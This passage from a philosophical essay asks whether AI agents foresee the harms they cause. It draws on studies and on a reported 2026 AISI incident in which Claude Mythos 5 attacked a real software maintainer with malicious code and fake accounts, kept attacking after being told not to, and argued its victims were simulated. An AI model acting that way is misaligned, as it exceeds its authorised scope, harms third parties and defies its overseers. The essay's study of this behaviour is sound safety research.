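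Each model gave 16 responses to every case. Three were about probability: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One came with no further guidance, and the other 12 presented each of four thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 10%, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another said that missing the disease was 9 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that gained 9 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point otherwise. Anyone who maximises expected value should choose the same way in all three.

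The researchers fitted their formulas on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability responses and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability responses. The score was the fraction of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formulas on two domains and two ways of presenting the stakes, then tested them on the third of each. Less capable models took precautions more often as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

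A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other responses together. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance.

On the interpretationist view, these results directly support attributing beliefs to the most capable models, since an inferred belief predicted their behaviour well even in a domain that was not used for fitting. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for these models and leave open whether they literally have beliefs.

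A mentalist can accept every prediction and still doubt that one internal state produced the responses. All 16 prompts described the same patient and asked for reasoning first, so a model could have worked out the risk afresh each time from details such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Its responses would then agree because it used the same method, even though no estimate lasted from one prompt to the next. In the folder case, having such a method would show only what the agent would conclude if it considered the danger.

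Smolin and Wilder use the model's own reports to set the scale of z, so a model that reported a tenth of its credence would get a z that was ten times too low. Prompts that state a threshold can reveal this, because such a model, if it acted on its real credence, would screen patients at a reported risk of 1% when told to screen at 10%. Of the three models the researchers examined closely, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to acting at the instructed thresholds, which is evidence that its reports and choices share a scale. But the model could also have written an estimate in its reasoning and compared that with the threshold, in which case a bias in the estimate would affect both its report and its choice. The lowest threshold in the study was 5%, so the results provide little evidence about how models treat risks near 1%.

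For capable models, the decisions carried little information about the truth beyond what z already contained. This result looks better than the one Yamin and colleagues obtained for stated probabilities, but the test was easier because the researchers inferred z from all 16 responses, including the decisions.

### Framing effects and rigid behaviour

Weaker models often needed a higher z before they would act if the prompt described the decision as a bet. In an invented example, a model might recommend screening a patient at a z of 15% but accept an equivalent bet only at 30%. The model could have had a single belief about the patient and been more cautious about betting, and Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might explain the difference. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities, so the prompt affects how they turn a belief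 into a number or a choice. These effects mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

The results seem to conflict with RiskEval, in which models kept answering questions however heavy the penalty for a mistake. Differences between the models can't fully explain this, because both studies tested DeepSeek-V3.2. The tasks also differed. In RiskEval, a model had to withhold its own answer, which its training may have discouraged, while in Smolin and Wilder's study both options were ordinary recommendations and neither required refusing a question. The instructions differed too, since RiskEval's penalties implied thresholds of up to 99%, while Smolin and Wilder's thresholds ranged from 5% to 33%.

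More importantly, a model's decisions can be predictable even if it ignores the stakes, as RiskEval's models seemed to. Suppose a model screens every patient whose z is above 30%, whatever costs the prompt states. An observer could still predict its decisions perfectly from z, because Smolin and Wilder's main analysis estimates a separate threshold for each prompt and doesn't assume that the model follows the instructions. A good score in that analysis therefore shows that a model's decisions depend on how likely it thinks something is, but not that they depend on how bad it would be. The evidence that the strongest models also respond to the stakes is that their thresholds moved roughly as instructed. Running both tests on the same models, with the same range of penalties, would show how much the two sets of results still conflict.

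### Whether the numbers obey the rules of probability

Smolin and Wilder fit one number to one event per case, so they don't check whether a model's numbers for related events are consistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this on forecasting questions using three rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, a narrower event should never get a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, and rewording a question should not change the probability.

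When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, the three models they tested broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios, with few exceptions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the researchers asked the questions in a single chat, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues infer that models can apply the rules but have no lasting common representation that keeps separate conversations consistent.

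Neither figure shows whether a model has one belief about an event. The researchers counted every violation, however small. If a model's reports scatter around a single z, two reports about an event and its negation will rarely add up to exactly 100%, so Smolin and Wilder's account predicts many violations between chats. A model could also be consistent within a chat without a shared belief, because it can see its earlier answer of 40% and subtract it from 100%. To learn whether Gemini thought the narrower outcome more likely, researchers would need to ask each question many times and compare the averages.

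Beliefs should also change according to Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. Suppose the disk-space agent puts the risk to the folder at 5%, then reads a log message that it considers four times as likely if the folder is the only copy as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 19 by four, which gives a risk of about 17%. If the agent says 10% instead, it contradicts its own earlier judgements. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure departures of this kind. Models updated almost as Bayes' rule requires under some methods of taking in evidence, but seemed to follow learned rules of thumb under others. The rules of thumb often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, so reasoning perfectly from them did not help.

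An agent that moves to 10% may therefore have a sensible credence that doesn't follow from its other judgements. Its incoherence would make it irrational, but Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an irrational agent from something like a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply. Incoherence also seems to decline as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared purely pre-trained models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones stayed closer to Bayes' rule.

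### Fragmented belief

Many people struggle to think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this puzzle to argue that a person can have access to information for one purpose but not for another. They develop an idea from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who held in the 1980s that a mind may be divided into fragments that guide it on different occasions. In a case based on one of Lewis's, Andy acts as if Charing Cross Road runs east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, and as if it runs north to south when he takes the train.

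Another of Elga and Rayo's cases is a witness to a crime. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from a line-up, but confidently describes a fat, beardless face to a police artist. Elga and Rayo represent her state with an access table, which lists the information available to her under each condition. Saying that she believes the culprit had a beard would wrongly predict the sketch, and calling her uncertain would be wrong because she doesn't hesitate in either task. Saying that she believes both that he had a beard and that he didn't would be equally true of a witness who picked beardless men and described a bearded one, so it doesn't specify which answer she gives in which task.

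In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo apply the idea to credences. Each condition gets its own set of probabilities, which must be coherent, and a rational agent maximises expected utility by the set for the condition it is in. An access table for the disk-space agent might look like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | Credence that deletion will destroy the only copy |
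|---|---|
| Someone asks about the risk | 5% |
| The agent is choosing its next command | 0.5% |

By this table, the agent's answer is sincere and its deletion is rational, even though the two are inconsistent. The opposite pattern could hold for Tom, who calls his dog harmless but puts on gloves to take its bowl away. He might have access to the danger when he handles the dog but not when he talks about it. Elga and Rayo reject the simple rule that a person believes whatever they can access under some condition. They would attribute a belief only when the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. So the 5% in the first row would not be enough by itself to make the agent's credence 5%.

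Fragmentation could be useful. The philosopher Andy Egan, whose work Elga and Rayo discuss, suggests that creatures like humans may need it because their senses produce beliefs immediately and are sometimes wrong. If the mind is divided, a mistake in one part need not spread to the rest. A language model may be divided for a different reason. Training may teach it to discuss risks from one kind of text and to write commands from another, and what it learns about risks may not affect how it writes commands.

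The main danger for a fragmented account is that it can fit anything. An access table with a separate row for every prompt would just list what the agent does. Elga and Rayo reply that a good table has enough rows to account for the agent's rational behaviour and few enough to describe it systematically. Smolin and Wilder set the same kind of standard, because they also have to stop their account from explaining every possible response. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation promising but calls the picture of separately stored fragments "a crude simplification". Elga and Rayo can partly accept this, because they don't claim that the rows match separate parts of a mind. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes fragmentation from accounts that explain limited access by how thinkers process their representations. For example, an agent could have all the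 relevant facts about a folder in its context but not have done the reasoning that connects them.

### Telling noise from fragmentation

Repeated trials can help distinguish fragmentation from noise, because noise averages out. Suppose researchers ask an agent about the risk to each of 100 folders 50 times, and also give it 50 chances to delete each one, with the same gain and loss every time. If one number lies behind both, the agent should delete folders less often when its average reported risk for them is higher. If the agent reports an average risk of 10% for one folder and 5% for another, but reliably deletes the first more often, no single number can explain both patterns under Smolin and Wilder's rules, unless the agent cares more about the second folder's contents. If the agent deletes every folder more readily than its reports would justify, that isn't evidence of fragmentation,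 because the agent might just have a high threshold.

Researchers could also give the agent new information, such as a report that the backup failed. If a single belief guides both what the agent says and what it does, the report should change both, at least when the agent has a strong reason to protect the files. If only its answers change, the information is available for answering questions but not for choosing commands. To help identify the cause, researchers could give the agent more time to reason before it acts. If its choices then match its answers, the obstacle was probably a missing step of reasoning.

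Smolin and Wilder allowed each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which should have improved the predictions if reports and decisions had drawn on different beliefs. Across all nine models and three domains, the predictions hardly changed. This is evidence against separate beliefs for reporting and deciding, at least in these tasks.

Smolin and Wilder's result does not rule out the kind of division that matters most for the folder. All 16 prompts named the event, so an access table might put them in a single row. An agent clearing a disk may have no prompt about anybody's only copy, and what it can access while writing commands may differ from what it can access when someone raises the danger. A fairer test would infer z from an agent's answers and use it to predict the commands the agent issues midway through a long task in which nobody mentions the risk. They call moving beyond single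 decisions an important next step.

### The weights, the instance or a persona

Investigators have to decide which responses to group together before they can look for one degree of belief behind them. Every conversation with a model is evidence about a belief that belongs to its weights, but only responses that share the same context are evidence about a belief that belongs to one instance. Smolin and Wilder also mention a third candidate, the model while it plays a particular persona, such as a cautious system administrator. A persona can appear in many conversations, so evidence about its belief could come from more than one instance, but only from responses the model gives while playing that persona.

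To compare the weights with the instance, the researchers had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning without asking for a number, then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's reports on a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the other half came from differences among reports that followed the same reasoning.

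The reasoning affected decisions as well as reports. In a second experiment, with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, an observer generally predicted a model's responses better, and sometimes much better, from other responses that followed the same reasoning than from responses that followed different reasoning, but the latter still had some predictive value. The weights therefore incline a model to judge a case a certain way, and what an instance writes can move it away from that judgment. The figure of one half comes from only two models, neither among the strongest in the study, and could be different for an agent at work.

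Smolin and Wilder did not test personas, but researchers could use their method to do so. They could infer z from a conversation in which the model plays the cautious administrator, then check whether that value predicts a second conversation with the same persona better than one with a different persona. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because the model might be portraying how an administrator would judge the risk. For a single deletion, the choice between the persona's credence and the instance's matters less than it seems, because the instructions that set up the persona are part of the instance's context, and the instance's credence already reflects any effect they had.

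Whether an instance reasons can matter more than which line of reasoning it follows. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B a test result for an imaginary protein and all the figures needed to calculate how likely it was to be each of four types. The correct probability for the most likely type was 97%. The model gave 64% with its reasoning mode off and 97% with it on. An investigator who lets a model reason about a folder may therefore obtain a credence that the original agent, which issued its command immediately, never had.

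For an agent that did reason, these results favour starting from the text it wrote. Suppose an agent's reports of the risk to a folder have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across many fresh runs, and half of the variance comes from the reasoning. The reasoning and the remaining sources of variation then each contribute a standard deviation of about 7 points. An investigator who restarts the agent hundreds of times and averages its answers will get a precise estimate of the average over all lines of reasoning, but that average will typically be about 7 points away from the figure for the line the agent took. If the investigator instead restores the agent's reasoning up to the command and averages 25 answers from there, the random error falls to about 1.4 points. Answers probably vary less for risks close to zero, but testing against a 1% threshold would still require many more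 of them.

Each answer should come from a separate copy of the restored context. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answers the same question repeatedly in one sequence, its predictions can drift without new evidence. The investigator also needs the full text of the model's reasoning. Filbry and colleagues could read all of Gemma's reasoning, but Google's interface returned only a summary of Gemini's, so an outsider trying to learn what a Gemini agent expected when it acted could not restore the full text that led to the act.

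## Agents that recognise a danger when asked and act anyway

Most experiments so far measure how sure models are of an answer, a diagnosis or a forecast. Other researchers have tested whether agents recognise that an action could hurt someone, and whether they then avoid it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that agents usually recognise the danger when asked but take the risk anyway.

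The study used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates the software an agent uses, so that mistakes have no real effects. Several agents attempted 144 tasks. The researchers kept the runs in which another model judged that the agent had done something risky, then removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, which left 328 runs. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

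The researchers built three tests from each case. In the knowledge test, a model read a short, abstract description like the one above and answered whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it read the full record of the run, including the user's instructions, the agent's commands and their results, and answered the same question. In the execution test, it took over as the agent from a point before the risky action. Another model then scored its conduct from 0 to 3, and it passed only if it scored 3, which meant completely safe conduct.

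All nine models recognised the danger in over 98% of the abstract descriptions. When given the full records, they recognised it in 78% of cases on average, but as agents they acted safely in only 13%, with individual models ranging from 5% to 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 88% of the records as risky but passed only 18% of the execution tests, so in at least 70% of cases it recognised the danger in the record but failed to act safely itself. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was no smaller for more capable models.

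Some of this gap comes from how Tang and colleagues chose and marked the cases. They selected cases in which agents had already acted riskily, so the 13% doesn't estimate how often agents act safely in general. Because every case was risky, a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on both recognition tests. The strict pass mark explains less of the gap. GPT-4o passed 9% of the execution tests with an average score of 0.95, so even with a pass mark of 2, it could have passed at most 43%.

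The yes-or-no answers are a bigger limitation for judging foresight, because an agent that puts the risk of data loss at 2% and one that puts it at 60% could both call a deletion risky. The full record also contains the risky command and its result, whereas the acting model had to notice the danger in advance. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

### The July 2026 incident

More recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, was measuring how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.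 In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was still unsure in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

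Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the incident with simulated tools. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into notes, which replace the full record in its context. The researchers took the notes from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and inserted up to 16 clarifications. Some of these stated that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. Starting from each version of the notes, they either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns or asked it a direct question.

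With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it went on attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. These replays reproduce Tang and colleagues' result with 2026 models, and the comparison is fairer because the question and the action started from the same notes. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

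The replays also began in the middle of an attack, with notes that already listed the next hostile steps. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The perfect attack rate may therefore partly measure how rarely an agent abandons a plan it has already started. In a separate evaluation, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises that did not begin mid-attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer.

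At least four explanations could account for the gap between what agents answer and what they do, and different runs may have different explanations.

### Knowledge that the agent never retrieved

An agent may know that unchecked deletions are dangerous but not think of this while clearing a disk, just as Nadia knew about the children but didn't think of them at the bend. Tang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they added safety guidelines to the agents' instructions, safe conduct rose from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 16% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1, although the models' underlying knowledge was the same. But the guidelines also told the agents how to behave, so they may have changed the agents' priorities as well as reminding them of the risks.

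In the AISI replays, models wrote about possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the danger may not have occurred to them, though agents don't write down everything they take into account. That explanation is less plausible when an agent's notes include a statement that real people will suffer. Even then, the agent might process the statement without connecting it to its next command.

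If this explanation is right, no credence in the harm was in the agent's mind when it acted. At most, the agent had a fragmented belief that it could use to answer questions but not to choose commands. Researchers could test this by asking an agent, before each command, to state what the command will change and for whom, without advising it what to do. A comparison group would answer an equally long question about something else. If the question about the command's effects alone made agents much safer, many of them had probably been overlooking the danger. However, an agent that writes "this will probably destroy someone's only copy" and then deletes the folder has not overlooked the danger.

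### Belief that nobody real was at risk

An agent that thinks it is in a simulation can recognise that an attack would hurt real people and still not expect to hurt anyone. Let r be its credence that the situation is real, and h its credence that the harm will follow if it is. If nobody can be harmed in a simulation, its credence in the harm is

p = r × h.

Suppose the disk-space agent puts h at 60%. Its credence in a real loss then falls below the 1% threshold only if r is below about 1.7%. The agent would have to be more than 98% sure that the machine was simulated, so merely suspecting it would not make the deletion an acceptable risk.

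Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued, circularly, that the exercise must be solvable and the other routes seemed blocked, so this target must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers describe this as "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task.

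A separate set of incidents provides similar evidence. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, other instances of Mythos 5 later examined the tool outputs from one incident out of context, and judged that 79% of them came from real systems. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish, although the share of outputs it judged real isn't its credence that the whole situation was real.

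A badly supported belief can still be sincere. If Mythos 5 had talked itself into believing that the maintainer was simulated, as Haji's Susan talks herself into believing that she needn't pay her taxes, its credence in real harm could have been low when it acted. Alexander and Ferzan would judge its recklessness by that low credence, whereas Albuquerque would judge it by what its evidence supported. But the model might instead have written that the maintainer was simulated only to justify a plan it had already settled on, in which case its credence in the harm could have been high throughout.

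Changing the model's activations could help separate these possibilities. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searches a model's activations for unspoken awareness of being tested and studies the effect of suppressing it. Researchers could likewise look for a representation of the maintainer as simulated and suppress it. If the attacks stopped, that belief had probably been guiding the model. Researchers could also reverse the incentive by giving the model a harmless task that it can complete only if the maintainer is a real person, such as getting an independent opinion on some code. If the same clues now led the model to conclude that the maintainer was real, it would be fitting its conclusions to its task.

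Believing that other people are simulated makes harm seem less likely, whereas believing that it is being tested gives a model a reason to behave well whatever it expects. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, also wrote much more often that they might be in a safety test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to better training, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they suspected a test. If that suspicion explains their caution, a model that holds back may have no higher credence in the harm than one that attacks.

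### Harm judged likely but given little weight

An agent may also expect the harm and go ahead because finishing the task matters more to it. Its credence when it acts could then be as high as its answers suggest.

The reasons models gave for stopping offer some support. In AISI's 100 exercises, when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to set up an account, whereas Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have given harm little weight, but it would have reasoned much the same way if it had thought nobody real was involved. GPT-6 Astra is just as hard to interpret, because its reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, but stated in 89% of all its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

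The replays are also consistent with this explanation, because a direct prohibition changed Mythos 5's conduct far more than facts about the victims did. An agent would behave this way if it cared about instructions and hardly at all about strangers, or if it took the strangers for characters in an exercise, since the rules of an exercise apply whether or not anyone in it is real. But Mythos 5 did not always follow instructions. XenoSpectrum describes 10 runs in which AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, and in 7 of them the model tried to attack along that route anyway.

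A better test would offer the agent two equally quick and reliable routes to finishing its task, one of which harms a stranger. Even slight concern for the stranger would lead it to choose the harmless route. If the agent avoids the harmful route when its notes describe the stranger as real, but chooses either route when they describe the stranger as simulated, it is taking the danger into account. Researchers could then gradually slow the harmless route and see when the agent switches. The switching point would depend on both the agent's credence that the stranger is real and its concern for the stranger, so researchers would also need to measure credence separately, for example by having the agent bet on whether the stranger is real.

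### A judgement that the question produced

The researchers' questions were answered not by the runs that attacked in AISI's main comparison, but by other runs that started from the same notes. The model may have formed the judgements in those answers only because it was asked. If so, the answers don't show whether the attacking agent had a high credence in the harm, a low one or none.

A question can prompt an agent to mention possibilities it hadn't written about. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. Mythos 5 may have suspected this in some runs without writing it down, but the question probably caused much of the difference.

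An agent's later answers can understate its foresight as well as overstate it. Järviniemi and colleagues took the 25 attacks in which the notes contained all 16 clarifications and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attacks went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, and gave more invalid arguments for this. Its observations didn't justify the change. When another model assessed the tool results, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. If an investigator asks only after the act, an agent that would have recognised the danger earlier could therefore answer that nobody real was at risk.

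To find out whether the judgement existed before the question, researchers could train a probe on the activations from many exercises to predict how the model would answer if asked about the harm. They would then apply the probe at the moment of action in new, uninterrupted runs, since questions can change a model's internal state, as Martorell and Bianchi found. As with any probe, they would also need to alter the state it measures. If this changes both the answer and the next command, the agent probably had the judgement when it acted, and the judgement was already influencing its choice.

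## Attributing foresight when the measures disagree

Even after more experiments, an investigator may have several different estimates of an agent's credence that a deletion would cause harm. For the disk-space agent, they are 5% (stated), 20% (token probability), 60% (probe) and under 1% (implied by the deletion). To decide what the agent foresaw, the investigator needs a rule for choosing among these estimates or combining them.

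### Words against deeds

Philosophers face a similar problem with people. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if their own were superior. Intellectualists hold that such people believe what they say. Marley-Payne rejects this view in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* but finds its motivation compelling at first sight. The motivation is that beliefs are intelligent states, and only states involved in language and conscious thought seem sophisticated enough to qualify.

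If we judge foresight by what the agent said, the disk-space agent foresaw a 5% risk. This rule fits Zimmerman's and Rosen's accounts, on which blame requires a conscious belief, as long as the agent made the statement before it acted. The main objection is that an agent can be insincere, or can learn in training to call everything safe. A defender could count only sincere reports, but an investigator would have to check sincerity against the agent's activations or its other choices, so the report alone would no longer determine what the agent foresaw.

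*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* gives action priority in deciding what someone believes, so a person who claims a belief but doesn't live accordingly doesn't fully have it. The paper argues that this approach directs attention to what matters most, which is how people act and react overall. It would also prevent an agent from avoiding a finding of foresight just by saying that it expected no harm.

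However, a rule based on choices excuses the wrong agents when it is applied to a single act. If the disk-space agent valued the files properly, its decision to delete them implies a credence in harm below 1%, so it was not reckless. The same reasoning would clear almost anyone who took an unjustified risk, because a more dangerous act is sensible only at a lower credence in harm. A defender of the rule should therefore infer credence from many choices, including bets with no files at stake, to avoid assuming that the agent cared about the files. This may work for the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, since one inferred credence predicted most of those models' decisions. This approach best fits the quality-of-will account of blame, because a broad pattern of choices can show both what an agent expected and how much it cared.

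### Access and influence

Levy's argument from fairness supports another rule, which would count only what the agent could easily use in its deliberation. It is hard to decide how easy that use must be. The safety guidelines that Tang and colleagues gave agents increased safe conduct in all eight models they compared, but by very different amounts. Safe conduct rose from 9% to 54% for GPT-4o, but only from 5% to 17% for Llama-3.1-70B. In another arrangement, the same model also acted as a reviewer, reading a general description of the situation and criticising each proposed command. Safe conduct then ranged from 45% to 80% across the models. A model could often recognise as a reviewer a danger that it had overlooked while acting.

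A defender can reply that the relevant instance is the one that acted, and that a danger was available to it only if it would have thought of the danger after a brief pause, without any new hint. This test leaves some cases unclear, but similar borderline cases arise with human memory.

A stricter rule counts only the internal states that led to the act. This fits Zimmerman's view that a belief must play a role in the agent's reasons. But the most callous agent, which recognises a 60% risk and gives it no weight, would escape blame. Zimmerman avoids this by also counting beliefs that an agent acts in spite of. An investigator could similarly count any internal state that would have changed the choice if the agent had had its own reason to protect the files. The amended rule also fits quality-of-will views.

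### Everything the agent contained

An investigator could instead credit the agent with all the information it contained, combining facts that its activations recorded separately, and conclude that it knew of the danger. Company law offers a precedent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes how courts convict corporations, which have no minds, partly by adding together what different employees knew. Courts do this to keep powerful organisations accountable.

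This rule is closest to capacity views such as Sher's, which don't require the agent to have noticed anything. But, as Elga and Rayo stress, an agent can have information without being able to access it when it is needed. The rule would count a large model as having foreseen almost every accident it caused, because its weights contain so much about computers, medicine and human affairs. A defender could narrow the rule to what the agent could have worked out from its context with a little reasoning. That standard is sensible, but it concerns what the agent could have foreseen rather than what it did foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually state the requirement about consequences this way, as "reasonable foreseeability". An agent that failed to meet it would be negligent rather than reckless.

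### No single value

The agent may have no single credence that these rules could identify. Schwitzgebel calls the people in his examples "in-between" cases, meaning that it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. On Elga and Rayo's fragmented account, the disk-space agent's foresight would be a list of credences, each paired with the conditions in which it applies. An investigator could also describe that foresight as a range from under 1% to 60%.

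Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends a different explanation. Someone may calmly say that death is not bad and then tremble with fear when it seems close. On Rowbottom's view, degrees of belief may be highly sensitive to context, so the calm statement and the fear could each reflect the person's credence at the time. If the agent's credence shifted in this way, its 5% could be genuine, but the credence that matters for blame is the one it had when it ran the command.

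A range this wide seems to leave the investigator unable to reach a verdict, since it includes both an acceptable risk and a probable loss. Keeling and Street think it quite possible that, even if language models have credences, researchers' attributions of those credences with existing techniques are generally false. If so, the agent's real credence could even lie outside the range.

A defender can reply that some conclusions hold whatever the number is. Alexander Guerrero's account of blame under moral uncertainty also suits this rule. He argues that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, because uncertainty about potential harm is a reason for restraint. If the disk-space agent could tell that its own estimates disagreed, it had a reason to ask someone before deleting anything.

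### Four patterns of disagreement

The rules differ on whether an agent foresaw a serious risk. The table applies them to four patterns that each end with the agent deleting somebody's only copy of a folder.

| Rule | Low report, high internal reading | High report, risky action | High internal reading that played no part | All readings low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent said | No | Yes | Only if it also reported the risk | No |
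| What it could use in deliberation | Only if it could retrieve the information | Yes, if it made the report before acting | Only if it could retrieve the information | No |
| What drove the act | Only if the internal state affected the choice, or would have if the agent had cared | Only if the reported risk affected the choice, or would have if the agent had cared | No | No |
| All the information it contained | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
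| What this deletion implies | No | No | No | No |
| A range of values | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |

The row for the deletion is "no" every time because a risky act, taken alone, always looks like the act of an agent that saw little risk.

An agent that puts the chance of harm at "under 1%" while a probe returns 60% resembles a liar. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception requires knowingly misleading someone, so researchers can identify a lie only if the model has beliefs to compare its statements with. The agent might also resemble someone who is self-deceived. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her business will fail but maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. She is aware of the signs at some level, but a motive biases what she believes.

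The loan suggests a way to tell the two apart, since a liar who expected the business to fail would be reluctant to put their own money into it. Researchers could similarly give the agent a task that it can complete only if the files survive. If the agent calls the folder safe to delete but quietly copies it before deleting it, it is behaving like a liar. If it deletes the folder and ruins its own task, it is more like the businesswoman, unless the 60% was never its own estimate.

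Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception is intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, those who think it is can explain why self-deceivers seem responsible, but have to posit some division in the mind to avoid paradox. For many language models, the comparison with self-deception fails before this question arises, because there is no motive. An agent that has learned to say "under 1%" about every risk isn't avoiding an unwelcome truth about this folder. Mythos 5's poor arguments for treating its victims as simulated are closer to self-deception, since they always favoured completing the task.

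An agent that writes "this will probably destroy the only copy" and then deletes the folder most closely resembles a weak-willed person, who does something despite judging that, all things considered, they shouldn't. Rosen holds that all blame begins with acts of this kind. But the agent's sentence describes a danger without judging that deletion would be wrong. The agent may have decided that disk space mattered more, which would make it indifferent rather than weak-willed, and more blameworthy on quality-of-will views. Many philosophers disagree with Rosen and require awareness only of the facts that make an act wrong. On their view, the agent's sentence could be enough for blame, even if the agent never thought about right and wrong.

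The comparison also assumes that the same agent made the judgement and acted against it. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a model judged the danger in one context and acted in another. If the credence belongs to the instance rather than the model, neither instance acted against its own judgement.

If the probe returns 60% but the state it measures played no part in the act, the agent may resemble someone who forgets, though it is more like a person who reads every word of a label while thinking about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a babysitter who forgets what an infant can eat and feeds her something she is allergic to. Most people would blame the babysitter, even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy. But she once knew about it and could have written herself a note, whereas the agent may never have connected a log about failed backups with the folder.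 The log is also still in the agent's context when it acts.

An agent comes closer to human forgetting when it condenses its work into notes during a long task. If it leaves out a warning about backups and later deletes the folder, it has lost the information through its own earlier action. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that people can be responsible for an unwitting harm if they were aware of doing something that risked forgetting. An investigator could therefore check whether the agent realised, while writing its notes, that the warning might matter.

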